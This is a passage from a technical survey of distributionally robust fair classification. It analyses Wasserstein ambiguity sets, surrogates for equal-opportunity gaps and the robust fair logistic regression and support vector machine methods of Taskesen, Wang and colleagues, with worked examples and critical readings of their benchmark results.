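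Taskesen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues remove the difficulty by requiring every distribution in the set to keep the observed share p̂(a, y) of each combination of group and label. The denominator is then a known number:

Q(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = (1 / p̂(a, 1)) × E_Q[ 1{Ŷ = 1, A = a, Y = 1} ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The rate is now linear in Q, so duality applies to the difference between the groups' rates in each direction. The four-applicant calculation in the last section already relied on this. Mandal and colleagues let the group shares vary, so they instead solve a linear program for each point on a grid of possible shares.

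An ambiguity set with fixed shares can contain the true distribution only if the true shares equal the observed ones. Wang and colleagues point out that the finite-sample guarantee otherwise fails. Exact equality is unlikely. For example, if qualified members of group 1 make up 30% of the population, their share in a sample of 300 has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points.

How much harm it does to fix the group shares in the ambiguity set depends on what one wants to guarantee. The overall loss depends directly on the shares. If a classifier is wrong about 10% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, its error rate is 14% when group 0 makes up a fifth of the population and 18% when it makes up two fifths. An adversary that must keep the shares fixed cannot produce this increase.

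The equal opportunity gap depends only on the features of the qualified people within each group, so a change in the shares alone does not change it. A set that contains the true feature distributions therefore still gives a valid upper limit on the gap when combined with the observed shares. Consistent with this, when Wang and colleagues extend their model to let the shares vary within a χ² ball, the shares affect the worst-case loss but not the fairness constraint. The extension restores the finite-sample guarantee, but it takes longer to solve and adds a parameter to tune, so they use fixed shares in practice.

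Demographic parity is more sensitive to differences between the sample and the true population in the proportion of each group that is qualified, because a group's acceptance rate depends on that proportion. Take a classifier that accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in both groups. If half of each group is qualified in the sample, the gap in acceptance rates is 0. If the true proportions are 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 0, the acceptance rates are 56% and 44%, a gap of 0.12.

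Changing the relative size of the groups, with each group otherwise the same, has no effect on either gap. It does change the overall acceptance rate when the groups' rates differ. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) base a definition of fairness on this fact in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*. If a classifier accepts 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, its overall acceptance rate falls from 80% to 40% as the share of group 1 rises from 0 to 1. The largest possible change equals the demographic parity gap, so a classifier with no gap has the same acceptance rate whatever the mix of groups. Ambiguity sets that fix the group shares exclude such changes in the mix.

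Ehyaei and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds with a radius of order N^(−1/2) and does not require the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution. In the theorem, they define the fairness gap by dividing by the groups' population shares, but their algorithm has to use the sample shares. Sampling error in the shares therefore remains, though it is usually small unless a group is rare.

### Surrogates for the gap

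Linearity in Q makes it easier to find the worst distribution, but the trainer must also find the best θ. Most small changes in θ leave every decision unchanged, but the gap jumps when a change moves a person across the threshold. The gap therefore doesn't indicate which small change in θ would reduce it, so most methods that improve θ step by step replace it with a surrogate.

Taskesen and colleagues compare three versions of the equal opportunity gap, based on decisions, on predicted probabilities and on the logarithms of those probabilities. Mean probabilities change smoothly with θ, but the resulting problem is not convex, so an algorithm may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Mean log-probabilities give a convex problem if the penalty weight is small enough. The three can disagree badly. Suppose each group has two qualified applicants, with these predicted probabilities of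 a positive label:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 0.99 and 0.41 | 0.7 and 0.7 | |
| True positive rate at threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.451 | −0.357 | 0.094 |

Under a method that controls only mean probabilities, this classifier would count as perfectly fair, although it rejects half the qualified members of group 1 and none in group 0. The error can be larger. If everyone in one group has a probability of 0.5, while 99% of the other group have 0.495 and the rest have 0.995, both means are 0.5 but the acceptance rates differ by 0.99. The means can also show a gap where none exists. If everyone in one group has a probability of 0.51 and everyone in the other has 0.99, the classifier accepts them all, but the means differ by 0.48.

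The two measures also disagree on real data. For plain logistic regression, Taskesen and colleagues report an average gap in true positive rates of 0.08 on Adult and 0.25 on COMPAS. The gap in mean probability is 0.17 on Adult and 0.12 on COMPAS, so the classifier is less fair on COMPAS by the first measure but less fair on Adult by the second.

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the difference between a surrogate and the fairness definition the "surrogate-fairness gap", and cites earlier work showing that perfectly satisfying a surrogate constraint does not guarantee demographic parity. Unbounded surrogates, such as the average signed distance from the decision boundary, are especially sensitive to people far from the boundary. In that average, one accepted person at a distance of 0.9 cancels out nine rejected people at 0.1.

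A surrogate that never falls below the true gap would avoid the problem, but only if it stays reasonably close to that gap. Wang and colleagues' convex surrogate, built from the hinge loss that support vector machines use, is never smaller than 1. A difference between two rates is never larger than 1, so limiting this surrogate guarantees nothing about the gap, however well it works in experiments. They also give a much closer upper bound, but it requires a yes-or-no variable for each training point and takes far longer to compute.

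*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) instead replaces the jump at the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve. Without scaling, the limit set on this surrogate could differ noticeably from the classifier's actual disparity. Multiplying the curve's input by 50 made it steeper, and the two then matched closely while accuracy remained high. In the example in the table, a curve this steep applied to the logistic scores would give a gap of almost exactly 0.5. However, the resulting problem is non-convex, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best classifier.

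Combining a surrogate with an ambiguity set gives a guarantee for the surrogate under every distribution in the set. This guarantee does not extend to acceptance rates, because the surrogate can differ from them even at a radius of zero. Users of such a method should therefore compute the actual rates on held-out data, at the threshold used for decisions.

### Classifiers that treat everybody alike

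A robust fairness constraint always has a solution, even with a tolerance of 0 and a huge radius, because a classifier that accepts everybody or rejects everybody has no gap under any distribution. Finding a solution is therefore no evidence that the requirements were reasonable.

Wang and colleagues prove that their constraint also allows a "non-trivial" classifier at any tolerance, meaning only that the weights and the offset are not all zero. The linear classifier in their proof again accepts everyone in the region that the adversary can reach.

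With a penalty, a constant prediction can achieve a lower objective than a classifier with a lower loss if α is large enough. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for everybody gives a log-loss of 0.693 and no gap under any distribution. Suppose another classifier has a loss of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3 under the worst distribution. Its objective is 0.5 + 0.3α, which is higher than 0.693 once α exceeds about 0.64.

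Published results can come close to those of a classifier that makes the same prediction for everybody. On COMPAS, Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.64 and a fairness gap of 0.23 for an ordinary support vector machine, and 0.56 and 0.06 for their robust fair version. In ProPublica's two-year file, about 55% of defendants have no recorded reoffence, so predicting "no reoffence" for everybody would be roughly as accurate as the robust classifier and would have no gap. A low gap is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy of the best constant prediction for comparison.

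### Wasserstein distance between groups

Ye, Hanasusanto and Xie (2024), in *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance*, use the Wasserstein distance to measure unfairness, whereas a Wasserstein ambiguity set uses it to measure how far a possible population is from the data. They minimise the largest distance between any two groups' outcome distributions, while keeping the total cost within a set margin of the lowest achievable. They treat the finite population as known and use no adversary or ambiguity set.

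For outcomes on a single scale, the optimal transport plan matches people by rank. In the table's example, it pairs 0.41 with 0.7 and 0.99 with 0.7. Each pair is 0.29 apart, so the type-1 distance is 0.29 even though the means are equal. For the decisions, which are 0 and 1 in one group and 1 and 1 in the other, the distance is 0.5, the gap in true positive rates. Ye and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no outcomes their measure is equivalent to the demographic parity gap.

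If the distance between two groups' score distributions is 0, their acceptance rates are equal at every threshold, which comparing means cannot ensure. A small nonzero distance still allows very different acceptance rates. If everyone in one group scores 0.5 and everyone in the other scores 0.499, the distance is 0.001, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier accepts one group and rejects the other. Matching whole distributions is also computationally hard. Ye and colleagues show that their problem is NP-hard in general, even with a linear outcome function and no limit on the cost.

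## Wasserstein balls with a fairness penalty

In the robust logistic regression of Taskesen and colleagues, a single adversary maximises the loss and the fairness penalty together. This limits the gap only loosely, but with a suitable surrogate for the gap, the training problem becomes a convex program that a standard solver can solve to optimality.

### The training problem

Logistic regression predicts a positive label with probability h(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)). The log-loss is −log h(x) for a qualified person (Y = 1) and −log(1 − h(x)) for an unqualified one (Y = 0). Equal opportunity enters through the mean log-probabilities of the qualified people in each group:

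U_log(θ, Q) = | E_Q[log h(X) | A = 1, Y = 1] − E_Q[log h(X) | A = 0, Y = 1] |

Most of the derivation depends on the fact that −log h(x) is also a qualified person's loss, which makes U_log the difference between the two groups' average losses among qualified people.

The ambiguity set 𝓑 is a type-1 Wasserstein ball with the prices κ_A and κ_Y for changing a recorded group or label, and with the observed shares p̂(a, y) fixed. The problem is then

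min over θ of max over Q in 𝓑 of { E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] + α U_log(θ, Q) }

Two things stand in the way of solving it: the absolute value in U_log and the infinite number of distributions in the ball.

### Splitting the absolute value

The absolute value of u is the larger of u and −u, so the worst case of the whole objective is the larger of two worst cases. In one, the penalty applies when group 0 has the higher loss, and in the other, when group 1 does.

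Take the case where group 0 has the higher loss. The shares are fixed, so each group's average is an ordinary expectation divided by a known number. Collecting terms gives a weighted log-loss, in which each person's loss has a factor w:

- 1 + α/p̂(0, 1) for qualified members of group 0
- 1 − α/p̂(1, 1) for qualified members of group 1
- 1 for everybody who is unqualified

In the other case, the two groups swap roles. So the fairness penalty in effect gives more weight to the qualified people whom the model fits worse and less to those it fits better.

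Suppose that 40% of the sample are qualified members of group 1, 5% are qualified members of group 0, and 55% are unqualified, with average losses of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. The overall loss is 0.435. With α = 0.025, the penalty is 0.025 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.0125, which brings the total to 0.4475. Multiplying the losses of qualified members by the factors, 1.5 for group 0 and 0.9375 for group 1, gives the same total, since 0.05 × 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.9375 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.4475. Swapping the groups gives 0.4225, and the objective uses the larger of the two totals.

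### From the worst distribution to a norm

Assume for now that the analyst trusts the recorded groups and labels completely, so that the adversary can move only features. Duality turns each worst case into

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + (1/N) Σᵢ max over x of [ wᵢ ℓ(θ; x, yᵢ) − λ‖x − xᵢ‖ ] }

A short lemma removes the remaining maximisation over x for each training sample. A qualified person's loss is nearly flat when the score θᵀx is high and close to a straight line with slope −1 when it is very low. Moving the features by a distance d changes the score by at most d‖θ‖\*, where ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. If the ground cost uses Euclidean distance, this norm is the ordinary length of θ. If it uses the largest change in any single feature, the norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The weighted loss therefore rises by at most wᵢ‖θ‖\* per unit of distance, and it approaches this rate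 over long moves in the worst direction.

If λ is at least wᵢ‖θ‖\*, no move is worth its cost, and the maximum is just the loss at the original point. If λ is any smaller, ever longer moves bring ever larger gains, and the maximum is infinite. So the search over all possible x reduces to one condition on λ. The smallest λ that works for everybody is the largest factor times ‖θ‖\*, which gives

J₀(θ) = ρ (1 + α/p̂(0, 1)) ‖θ‖\* + (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

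J₁ is the same with the groups swapped, and training minimises the larger of J₀ and J₁. A norm is convex, and so is a log-loss multiplied by a nonnegative factor, so the whole problem is convex.

With full trust, robustness amounts to a penalty on large weights, as in logistic regression without a fairness term, but the strength of that penalty depends on which group has the higher loss. With ρ = 0.05 in the example, the coefficient on ‖θ‖\* is 0.075 in J₀ and about 0.053 in J₁.

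The lemma also shows what the worst distributions look like, and they are not very plausible. The adversary gains most by taking a tiny fraction of the qualified people in the group with the higher loss and moving them very far. With a radius of 0.05, it can move 0.1% of the mass by 50 units, which is 50 standard deviations if the features are standardised. I would therefore judge this model more by how well the weight penalty works on new data than by the protection against these distributions.

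The formal guarantee on fairness is weak too. Since the loss cannot be negative, an optimal objective value v guarantees only that U_log is at most v/α. With v = 0.45 and α = 0.025, this limit is 18, about twice the difference of 9.2 between predicted probabilities of 1 and 0.0001 on the logarithmic scale.

### When the records may be wrong

With finite κ_A and κ_Y, the adversary may also change a person's group or label. Each training sample then has four possible records, and the worst case for J₀ becomes the minimum, over λ ≥ (1 + α/p̂(0, 1))‖θ‖\* and four numbers μ(a, y), of

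λρ + Σ p̂(a, y) μ(a, y) + (1/N) Σᵢ max over (a, y) of [ w(a, y) ℓ(θ; xᵢ, y) − λκ_A|a − aᵢ| − λκ_Y|y − yᵢ| − μ(a, y) ]

The numbers μ(a, y) keep the share of each combination of group and label fixed. They penalise each combination enough that as many people leave it as enter it. The problem remains convex, with four conditions per sample instead of one in each of the two cases.

In their real-data experiments, Taskesen and colleagues set the distance weights for group changes and label changes to 0.5 each. A radius of 0.05 would then let the adversary change the recorded group of up to 10% of the sample, if it left features and labels unchanged. Changing a label raises the loss most where the model is confident and right. If someone with a positive label has a predicted probability of 0.9, changing the label raises the loss from about 0.11 to 2.30, before the fairness factors. Low trust in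 the labels therefore discourages confident predictions.

### The cap on the penalty weight

The factor 1 − α/p̂(a, 1) must not be negative for either group, so α can be at most the smaller of p̂(1, 1) and p̂(0, 1). Above this cap, one of the two cases would reward the model for fitting some qualified people badly, and the problem would no longer be convex.

The cap is restrictive when one group has few qualified members. At the cap, the factor for the smaller group is 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty can at most double the weight of its qualified members. If they make up 2% of the sample, they count as at most 4%. If the larger group's qualified members make up 40%, giving the smaller group's qualified members the same total weight would require a factor of 20.

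Taskesen and colleagues set α to half the cap in their real-data experiments, which gives a factor of at most 1.5. The non-white minority in the Drug data is small, so α is at most about 0.044 whatever the distribution of labels. In Adult, where few women have a positive label, α is about 0.018 if women make up a third of the sample. Plain logistic regression has an average U_log of 0.98 there, so the penalty adds only about 0.018 to its loss.

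An analyst who knows which group is worse off could relax the cap by minimising J₀ alone. J₀ stays convex until α reaches p̂(1, 1), which raises the cap in the example from 0.05 to 0.40. But J₀ alone rewards a gap in favour of group 0, so the analyst would have to check that training had not overshot and created one.

### Other fairness criteria

Taskesen and colleagues state that their method can handle other criteria, but they work out only equal opportunity. Extending the method to equalized odds takes little extra work. One can also compare the groups' mean values of log(1 − h), the log-probability of a correct refusal, among unqualified people. This log-probability is minus the loss for those people, so the penalty still changes only the factors on the losses. There are four combinations of signs instead of two, and the weight on the second gap has its own cap, the smaller of p̂(1, 0)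 and p̂(0, 0).

Demographic parity would compare the mean of log h over everyone in each group. For an unqualified person, log h(x) = log(1 − h(x)) + θᵀx, which is the negative loss plus a linear term, so convexity is unaffected. The cap on α becomes the smaller group's share of the whole sample, which is less restrictive. But log h is a poor surrogate here because unqualified people often have very low predicted probabilities, and one person with a probability of 0.001 contributes about as much to the sum as ten people with 0.5.

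### Synthetic data

In the first experiment, Taskesen and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in a majority group and 2,000 in a minority, each with two features and a label of qualified or unqualified assigned by coin toss. The first feature averages 6 for qualified and 2 for unqualified members of the majority, and −2 and −4 for the corresponding members of the minority, so it separates the groups better than it separates the labels. The second feature averages 0 for everybody.

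The experiment used a very small training sample (25 people according to the main text, 50 according to the appendix), with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. Compared with plain logistic regression, the robust fair model lowered the equal opportunity gap from 0.86 to 0.58, which is still very large, and accuracy from 69% to 62%. The data make a loss of accuracy unavoidable, because the second feature is useless for telling qualified from unqualified people and a linear classifier can only become fairer by relying less on the first. The two models differ in both the penalty and the radius, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

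In another synthetic experiment, Taskesen and colleagues examined overfitting by training on 100 of 400 samples with five values of α and plotting the loss against U_log for both the training and test data. For non-robust training, the training curve tends to be too optimistic. A radius of 0.01 brought the two curves closer.

### Four real datasets

The main experiment compares five classifiers, each trained on 150 samples. Three are logistic regressions: the plain one, the fair model with a radius of zero, and the robust fair model. The fourth, DOB+, which Donini, Oneto and colleagues published in 2018, is a support vector machine with a fairness constraint and no ambiguity set. *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels* (2020) explains that DOB+ limits the difference between the groups' average classifier outputs. In this experiment, the permitted difference is zero. The table below omits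 the fifth classifier, a fairness-constrained one that Zafar, Valera and colleagues published in 2017. It had a larger gap than the robust fair model on all four datasets.

To choose the radius, Taskesen and colleagues tried 50 values between 0.00005 and 0.5. They kept those whose validation accuracy was close enough to the best and picked the one with the smallest U_log. They then retrained on a fresh draw of 150 people and repeated this 100 times for each split into training and test data. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy, then the gap in true positive rates with its standard deviation.

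| Dataset | Plain | Fair | Robust fair | DOB+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.65; 0.25 ± 0.03 | 0.65; 0.24 ± 0.03 | 0.58; 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.58; 0.12 ± 0.07 |
| Drug | 0.78; 0.08 ± 0.06 | 0.78; 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.78; 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0.78; 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| Adult | 0.80; 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.80; 0.06 ± 0.05 | 0.79; 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.78; 0.08 ± 0.08 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.63; 0.17 ± 0.08 | 0.62; 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.61; 0.07 ± 0.06 | 0.61; 0.08 ± 0.06 |

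The penalty alone has almost no effect on COMPAS and Drug, as one would expect with such a small α. Nearly all of the improvement on these two datasets appears only when the radius is positive. On Adult, the robust model has the same gap as the non-robust fair model and slightly lower accuracy.

On COMPAS the gap more than halves, but accuracy drops by seven percentage points. This is partly due to how Taskesen and colleagues chose the radius. They set an accuracy threshold of 95% for Drug and Adult and 97% for Arrhythmia, but only 73% for COMPAS, reasoning that its features are mostly categorical and that fairness reduces accuracy more there. DOB+ reached almost the same accuracy and gap without an ambiguity set. With about 200 runs, the standard error of the difference between gaps of 0.11 and 0.12 would be around 0.007 even if the runs were independent, which they are not because they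 reuse the same data.

On the Drug dataset, the robust model has a smaller gap at equal accuracy, probably because it rejects almost everybody. Wang and colleagues report in the 2024 journal version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* that 78.1% of the labels in this dataset are negative, so a classifier that rejected everybody would have an accuracy of 0.78 and no gap. The robust model's accuracy is also 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.00.

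Arrhythmia is the most encouraging case. The labels are fairly balanced, and robustness lowers the gap from 0.12 to 0.07 while reducing accuracy by one percentage point. However, the standard deviations are as large as the improvement. They describe the spread between training samples, so somebody who trains only once on 150 records could easily end up with a robust classifier that is less fair than the non-robust one would have been.

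Neither table in the paper includes a robust logistic regression with α = 0, which would be a useful comparison. Robustness mostly acts as a penalty on large weights, and that penalty alone might produce much of the gain. This is more of a concern because the radius was chosen to give the smallest U_log, which favours small weights whether or not they make decisions fairer. Suppose two qualified people have scores of 2 and 1, so their predicted probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73. Dividing all the weights by 10 changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5, but the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.52 and U_log falls from 0.19 to 0.05. On COMPAS, U_log fell by nearly four fifths, from 0.28 to 0.06, while the gap in decisions fell by a little over half.

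In a supplementary experiment, Taskesen and colleagues chose the radius by the gap in actual decisions and also tuned a parameter for DOB+, the non-robust fair model. On COMPAS, the robust model had a gap of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.60, compared with 0.23 and 0.65 for DOB+. On Drug, the reduction in the gap shrank to 0.02, with a gap of 0.04 for the robust model and 0.06 for DOB+. On Adult there was again no difference.

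### Reruns by Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues reran the model twice to compare it with their own method. These reruns are not fully independent, since Viet Anh Nguyen is an author of both the original paper and the later ones, but they were not meant to make the older model look good.

In their 2021 preprint, Wang and colleagues used 300 training samples and trusted the records completely, so the adversary could move only features. On COMPAS, the robust logistic model had a gap of 0.09 and an accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.12 and 0.56 for DOB+. On Drug, the gap was 0.03 for the robust model and 0.12 for DOB+. A small gap therefore does not require low trust in the records.

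The 2024 journal version used 100 samples and added German Credit, with age as the sensitive attribute. The robust logistic model had a smaller gap than DOB+ on all five datasets. The differences were at most 0.02, and the standard deviations were between 0.02 and 0.08. On COMPAS, the gap was 0.16 for the robust model and 0.17 for DOB+.

The robust model has a smaller average gap than DOB+ in all 17 comparisons across both papers and the supplementary experiment. This is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the comparisons share datasets. The advantage is 0.02 or less in 12 of them. Four of the five larger differences are on Drug and Adult, where most labels are negative and a classifier can narrow the gap by accepting almost no one.

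Wang and colleagues conclude that both the robust logistic model and DOB+ kept the gap small on Drug and Adult by rejecting most people, and the F1 scores in the journal version are direct evidence of this. The F1 score combines the share of accepted people who are qualified with the share of qualified people who are accepted, and it is low for a classifier that rejects nearly everybody. On Drug, the robust logistic model scored 0.26 and an ordinary support vector machine 0.42, with almost equal accuracy. Together with the share of positive labels, these averages imply that the robust model accepted roughly 18% of the people with a positive label and the support vector machine about 35%.

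The same rerun also measured criteria that the penalty does not target. On COMPAS, the demographic parity gap was 0.14 for the robust logistic model and 0.23 for the support vector machine, and the larger of the two equalized odds gaps was 0.17 compared with 0.29. Both gaps were also smaller for the robust model on the other four datasets. On Drug and Adult, some of that improvement again comes from rejecting most people, which brings every acceptance rate close to zero.

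## Wasserstein balls with a fairness constraint

The penalised logistic model bounds the fairness gap only loosely, because its adversary maximises the sum of the loss and the penalty. Wang and colleagues instead require the equal opportunity gap to stay within a fixed tolerance η under every distribution in the ball. Their main model uses the classifier's actual decisions, so the limit applies to true positive rates rather than a surrogate. But it becomes slow at a few hundred training samples, and their fast convex version for larger training sets provides almost no guarantee on the gap.

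### Counting people near the boundary

The classifier accepts a person when the score s = wᵀx + b is at least 0, where w contains the weights and b is an offset. The ambiguity set is a type-∞ Wasserstein ball that fixes the share of each combination of group and label. We assume for now that the analyst trusts the recorded groups and labels. The adversary can then move each person's features by at most ρ, which changes the score by at most r = ρ‖w‖\*, where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm from the last section.

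Finding the worst distribution is now a matter of counting. A person with a score of at least r stays accepted wherever the adversary moves them, and a person with a score below −r stays rejected. The adversary can choose the decision for everybody in between. To widen the gap in favour of group 1, it makes the classifier accept all the borderline qualified members of group 1 and reject all those of group 0. The largest gap in this direction is

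(share of qualified group 1 with s ≥ −r) − (share of qualified group 0 with s ≥ r)

and swapping the groups gives the other direction. Ehyaei and colleagues prove a similar formula that also covers non-linear classifiers, using each person's distance from the decision boundary.

The four applicants from the section on ambiguity sets have x = 1 and 2 in group 1 and x = 0.5 and 3 in group 0, and the threshold is 0. With a radius of 0.6, the adversary can get the applicant at 0.5 rejected, so the worst-case gap is 0.5. Raising the offset from 0 to 0.2 increases that applicant's score to 0.7 and reduces the worst-case gap to 0. But the classifier now also accepts any unqualified applicants with x between −0.2 and 0.

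Without a Wasserstein ball, a fairness constraint can push people's scores towards the decision boundary. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that solving fair classification problems exactly tends to leave many people with scores close to 0, so slight changes in the data can undo the apparent fairness. With a ball of positive radius, people this close to the boundary count against the constraint.

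The objective is the worst-case misclassification probability, which counts everyone the adversary can push to the wrong side of the decision boundary. A score of exactly 0 counts as an error whatever the label, so a classifier with w = 0 and b = 0 has an error of 1, even though it accepts everyone and has no fairness gap.

### Strict inequalities

The exact constraint involves a strict inequality, because the classifier accepts people at a score of exactly 0 and rejects them only if s < 0. Standard solvers can't handle strict inequalities, only constraints that use ≤ or ≥.

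Suppose a classifier accepts applicants with x at or above a threshold t, and there are two qualified applicants, one in group 1 at x = 1 and one in group 0 at x = 0.5. For any fairness tolerance below 1, the classifier must accept both (t ≤ 0.5) or neither (t > 1). If the error falls only when t is above 1 and an analyst wants the smallest such t, there is no best choice, because 1.01 is better than 1.1, 1.001 is better than 1.01, and so on. Wang and colleagues describe the feasible set as open in general, meaning that it does not contain its boundary, and cite a theorem that rules out an exact mixed-integer formulation with bounded variables. The error count has the same problem, because a correct decision requires a score strictly on the right side of 0.

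Their remedy is a small margin ε > 0. When measuring the gap in favour of group 1, they count a member of group 1 as accepted if s > −ε, but a member of group 0 only if s ≥ 0. Rejecting a member of group 1 now requires s ≤ −ε, which a solver can handle. In the example, the second range becomes t ≥ 1 + ε and includes its endpoint. They also count a decision as correct only if the score is on the correct side of 0 by at least ε. The modified gap is never smaller than the true one and approaches it as ε goes to 0.

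Doubling w and b leaves every decision unchanged but makes ε half as large relative to the scores. The journal version therefore requires the length of the vector (w, b) to be at most 1. If ε is smaller than the solver's numerical tolerance, the solver may return w = 0 and b = 0 as the optimum. Wang and colleagues suggest finding the smallest usable ε by lowering it until this happens.

The 2021 preprint limits the gap in both directions. The 2024 journal version limits only the gap in favour of group 1, which it defines as the group that an unconstrained classifier favours. This reduces the number of constraints, but the trained classifier can then favour group 0 instead. Wang and colleagues therefore use the absolute gap when they evaluate their classifiers on test data.

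### The binary program and its guarantees

With the margin in place, training becomes a mixed binary program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. In the journal version, it minimises the average of the error variables tᵢ subject to these constraints:

- ε − yᵢsᵢ + r ≤ M tᵢ for everybody
- sᵢ + r + ε ≤ M λᵢ for qualified members of group 1
- r − sᵢ ≤ M λᵢ for qualified members of group 0
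- (average λᵢ in group 1) + (average λᵢ in group 0) − 1 ≤ η

Here yᵢ is 1 for a qualified person and −1 for an unqualified one, and M is a constant larger than any left-hand side. If the adversary can cause an error for person i, the first constraint forces tᵢ to be 1. Likewise, λᵢ must be 1 for members of group 1 whom the classifier might accept and for members of group 0 whom it might reject. For the four applicants with r = 0.6 and a tiny ε, the λᵢ are 1 and 1 in group 1, and 1 and 0 in group 0. The last constraint then becomes 1 + 0.5 − 1 ≤ η, so the worst-case gap is 0.5, as before.

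The program has one binary variable for each person and a second for each qualified person. Solvers usually begin by letting these variables take fractional values. When M is large, a small fraction is often enough to satisfy a constraint, so the fractional solution gives little guidance and the solver may have to examine a great many combinations.

An optimal solution guarantees that, under every distribution in the ball, group 1's true positive rate exceeds group 0's by at most η and the misclassification probability is at most the program's optimal value. Any other feasible solution gives the same guarantees, but with its own objective value as the bound on misclassification. A solver that runs out of time may therefore still return a classifier with a valid limit on the gap, although a more accurate one may exist.

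These guarantees apply to new people only if the ball contains their distribution. In a synthetic experiment in the journal version, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 25 samples. All four fair classifiers had a gap of 0.056 on the training data, but their gaps on test data were between 0.33 and 0.40. Adding the ball lowered the binary model's test gap from 0.36 to 0.33 but raised the hinge model's from 0.33 to 0.40.

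The preprint's extended model lets the shares vary, which restores the finite-sample guarantee. It has a separate radius for each combination of group and label, proportional to (log n / n)^(1/d) for n people in that combination and d features, so smaller groups get larger radii. Like the textbook radii for other Wasserstein balls, these shrink very slowly as n grows and contain unknown constants, so Wang and colleagues choose the radius by cross-validation.

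### The convex hinge version

For larger samples, Wang and colleagues replace both the error count and the gap with versions of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys). The hinge measure of unfairness in favour of group 1 is

(mean of max(0, 1 + s) over qualified group 1) + (mean of max(0, 1 − s) over qualified group 0) − 1

The first term stands in for the share of group 1 that the classifier accepts, and the second for the share of group 0 that it rejects. The preprint uses the larger of this value and the value with the groups swapped. Both terms are convex, and taking the worst case over the ball only adds r inside each maximum. Training minimises the worst-case hinge loss while keeping the worst-case hinge measure at or below a limit ζ. The problem has no binary variables, and for some ground costs it is a linear program.

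The preprint's hinge measure is never below 1, so, as explained earlier, a limit on it guarantees nothing about the gap. Since max(0, v) is at least v, the preprint shows that without a ball the measure is at least 1 plus the absolute difference between the groups' mean scores. With a ball, each of the two terms gains r, so

worst-case hinge measure ≥ 1 + 2ρ‖w‖\* + |m₁ − m₀|

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of qualified people in groups 1 and 0. The two sides are equal if all these people have scores between −(1 + r) and 1 + r. In effect, the constraint limits the weights and the difference in mean scores. With ζ = 1.1, the value in the preprint's main experiment, the mean scores can differ by at most 0.1. A radius of 0.05 also limits ‖w‖\* to 1, and a radius of 0.5 limits it to 0.1.

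Neither limit controls the true positive rates. Suppose all qualified members of group 1 score 0.01 and all those of group 0 score −0.01, with ‖w‖\* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05. The worst-case hinge measure is 1 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 1.03, which is within the limit of 1.1, but the classifier accepts every qualified member of group 1 and none of group 0.

The constraint does not exclude any linear decision rule when ζ is above 1, because dividing w and b by a large enough number brings the hinge measure arbitrarily close to 1 without changing any decisions. The constraint affects decisions only because the hinge loss in the objective penalises scores close to 0.

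*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) uses the same arithmetic. Its convex relaxation turns a limit Δ on the gap in acceptance rates into a limit M(Δ − 1) on the difference in mean scores, where M bounds the size of the scores. This limit is negative for any Δ below 1, so in practice it becomes a parameter to tune. DOB+, the non-robust support vector machine from the last section, also limits the difference in mean scores. So when scores are moderate, the robust hinge constraint mainly adds a limit on the weights.

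A strict limit on the weights can make the classifier give everybody the same decision. If the weights are close to zero and most labels are negative, the hinge loss is lowest with an offset near −1. With ‖w‖\* at most 0.1, the classifier then accepts only people whose features are at least 10 units from zero, or 10 standard deviations for a single standardised feature. *Fair and Accurate Regression* found a similar effect for two earlier convex surrogates, whose best solutions were close to w = 0.

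The one-sided measure in the journal version can fall below 1, because its lower bound contains m₁ − m₀ without the absolute value. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 in favour of group 1 would require ζ = 0.1. The mean score of qualified people in group 0 would then have to exceed that in group 1 by at least 0.9, so the guarantee would come from strongly favouring group 0. Wang and colleagues set ζ in their experiments to half the hinge measure of an unconstrained classifier. If that measure is 1.6, ζ is 0.8, and group 0's mean score must be at least 0.2 higher than group 1's.

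### When groups or labels may be wrong

If the distance assigned to changing a recorded group or label is finite, its effect in a type-∞ ball differs from its effect in the type-1 ball of the logistic model, because records in a type-∞ ball do not share a budget. If changing a group counts as a distance of 0.5, an adversary with a radius of 0.5 can change any number of group records at once, provided that the overall shares stay the same.

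Wang and colleagues therefore add a parameter γ, the largest proportion of the sample whose recorded group or label may change. Setting γ = 0 means fully trusting the records, while γ = 1 adds no extra limit. If a person's record changes, their features can still change too, but only by a distance of ρ minus the distance assigned to the record change.

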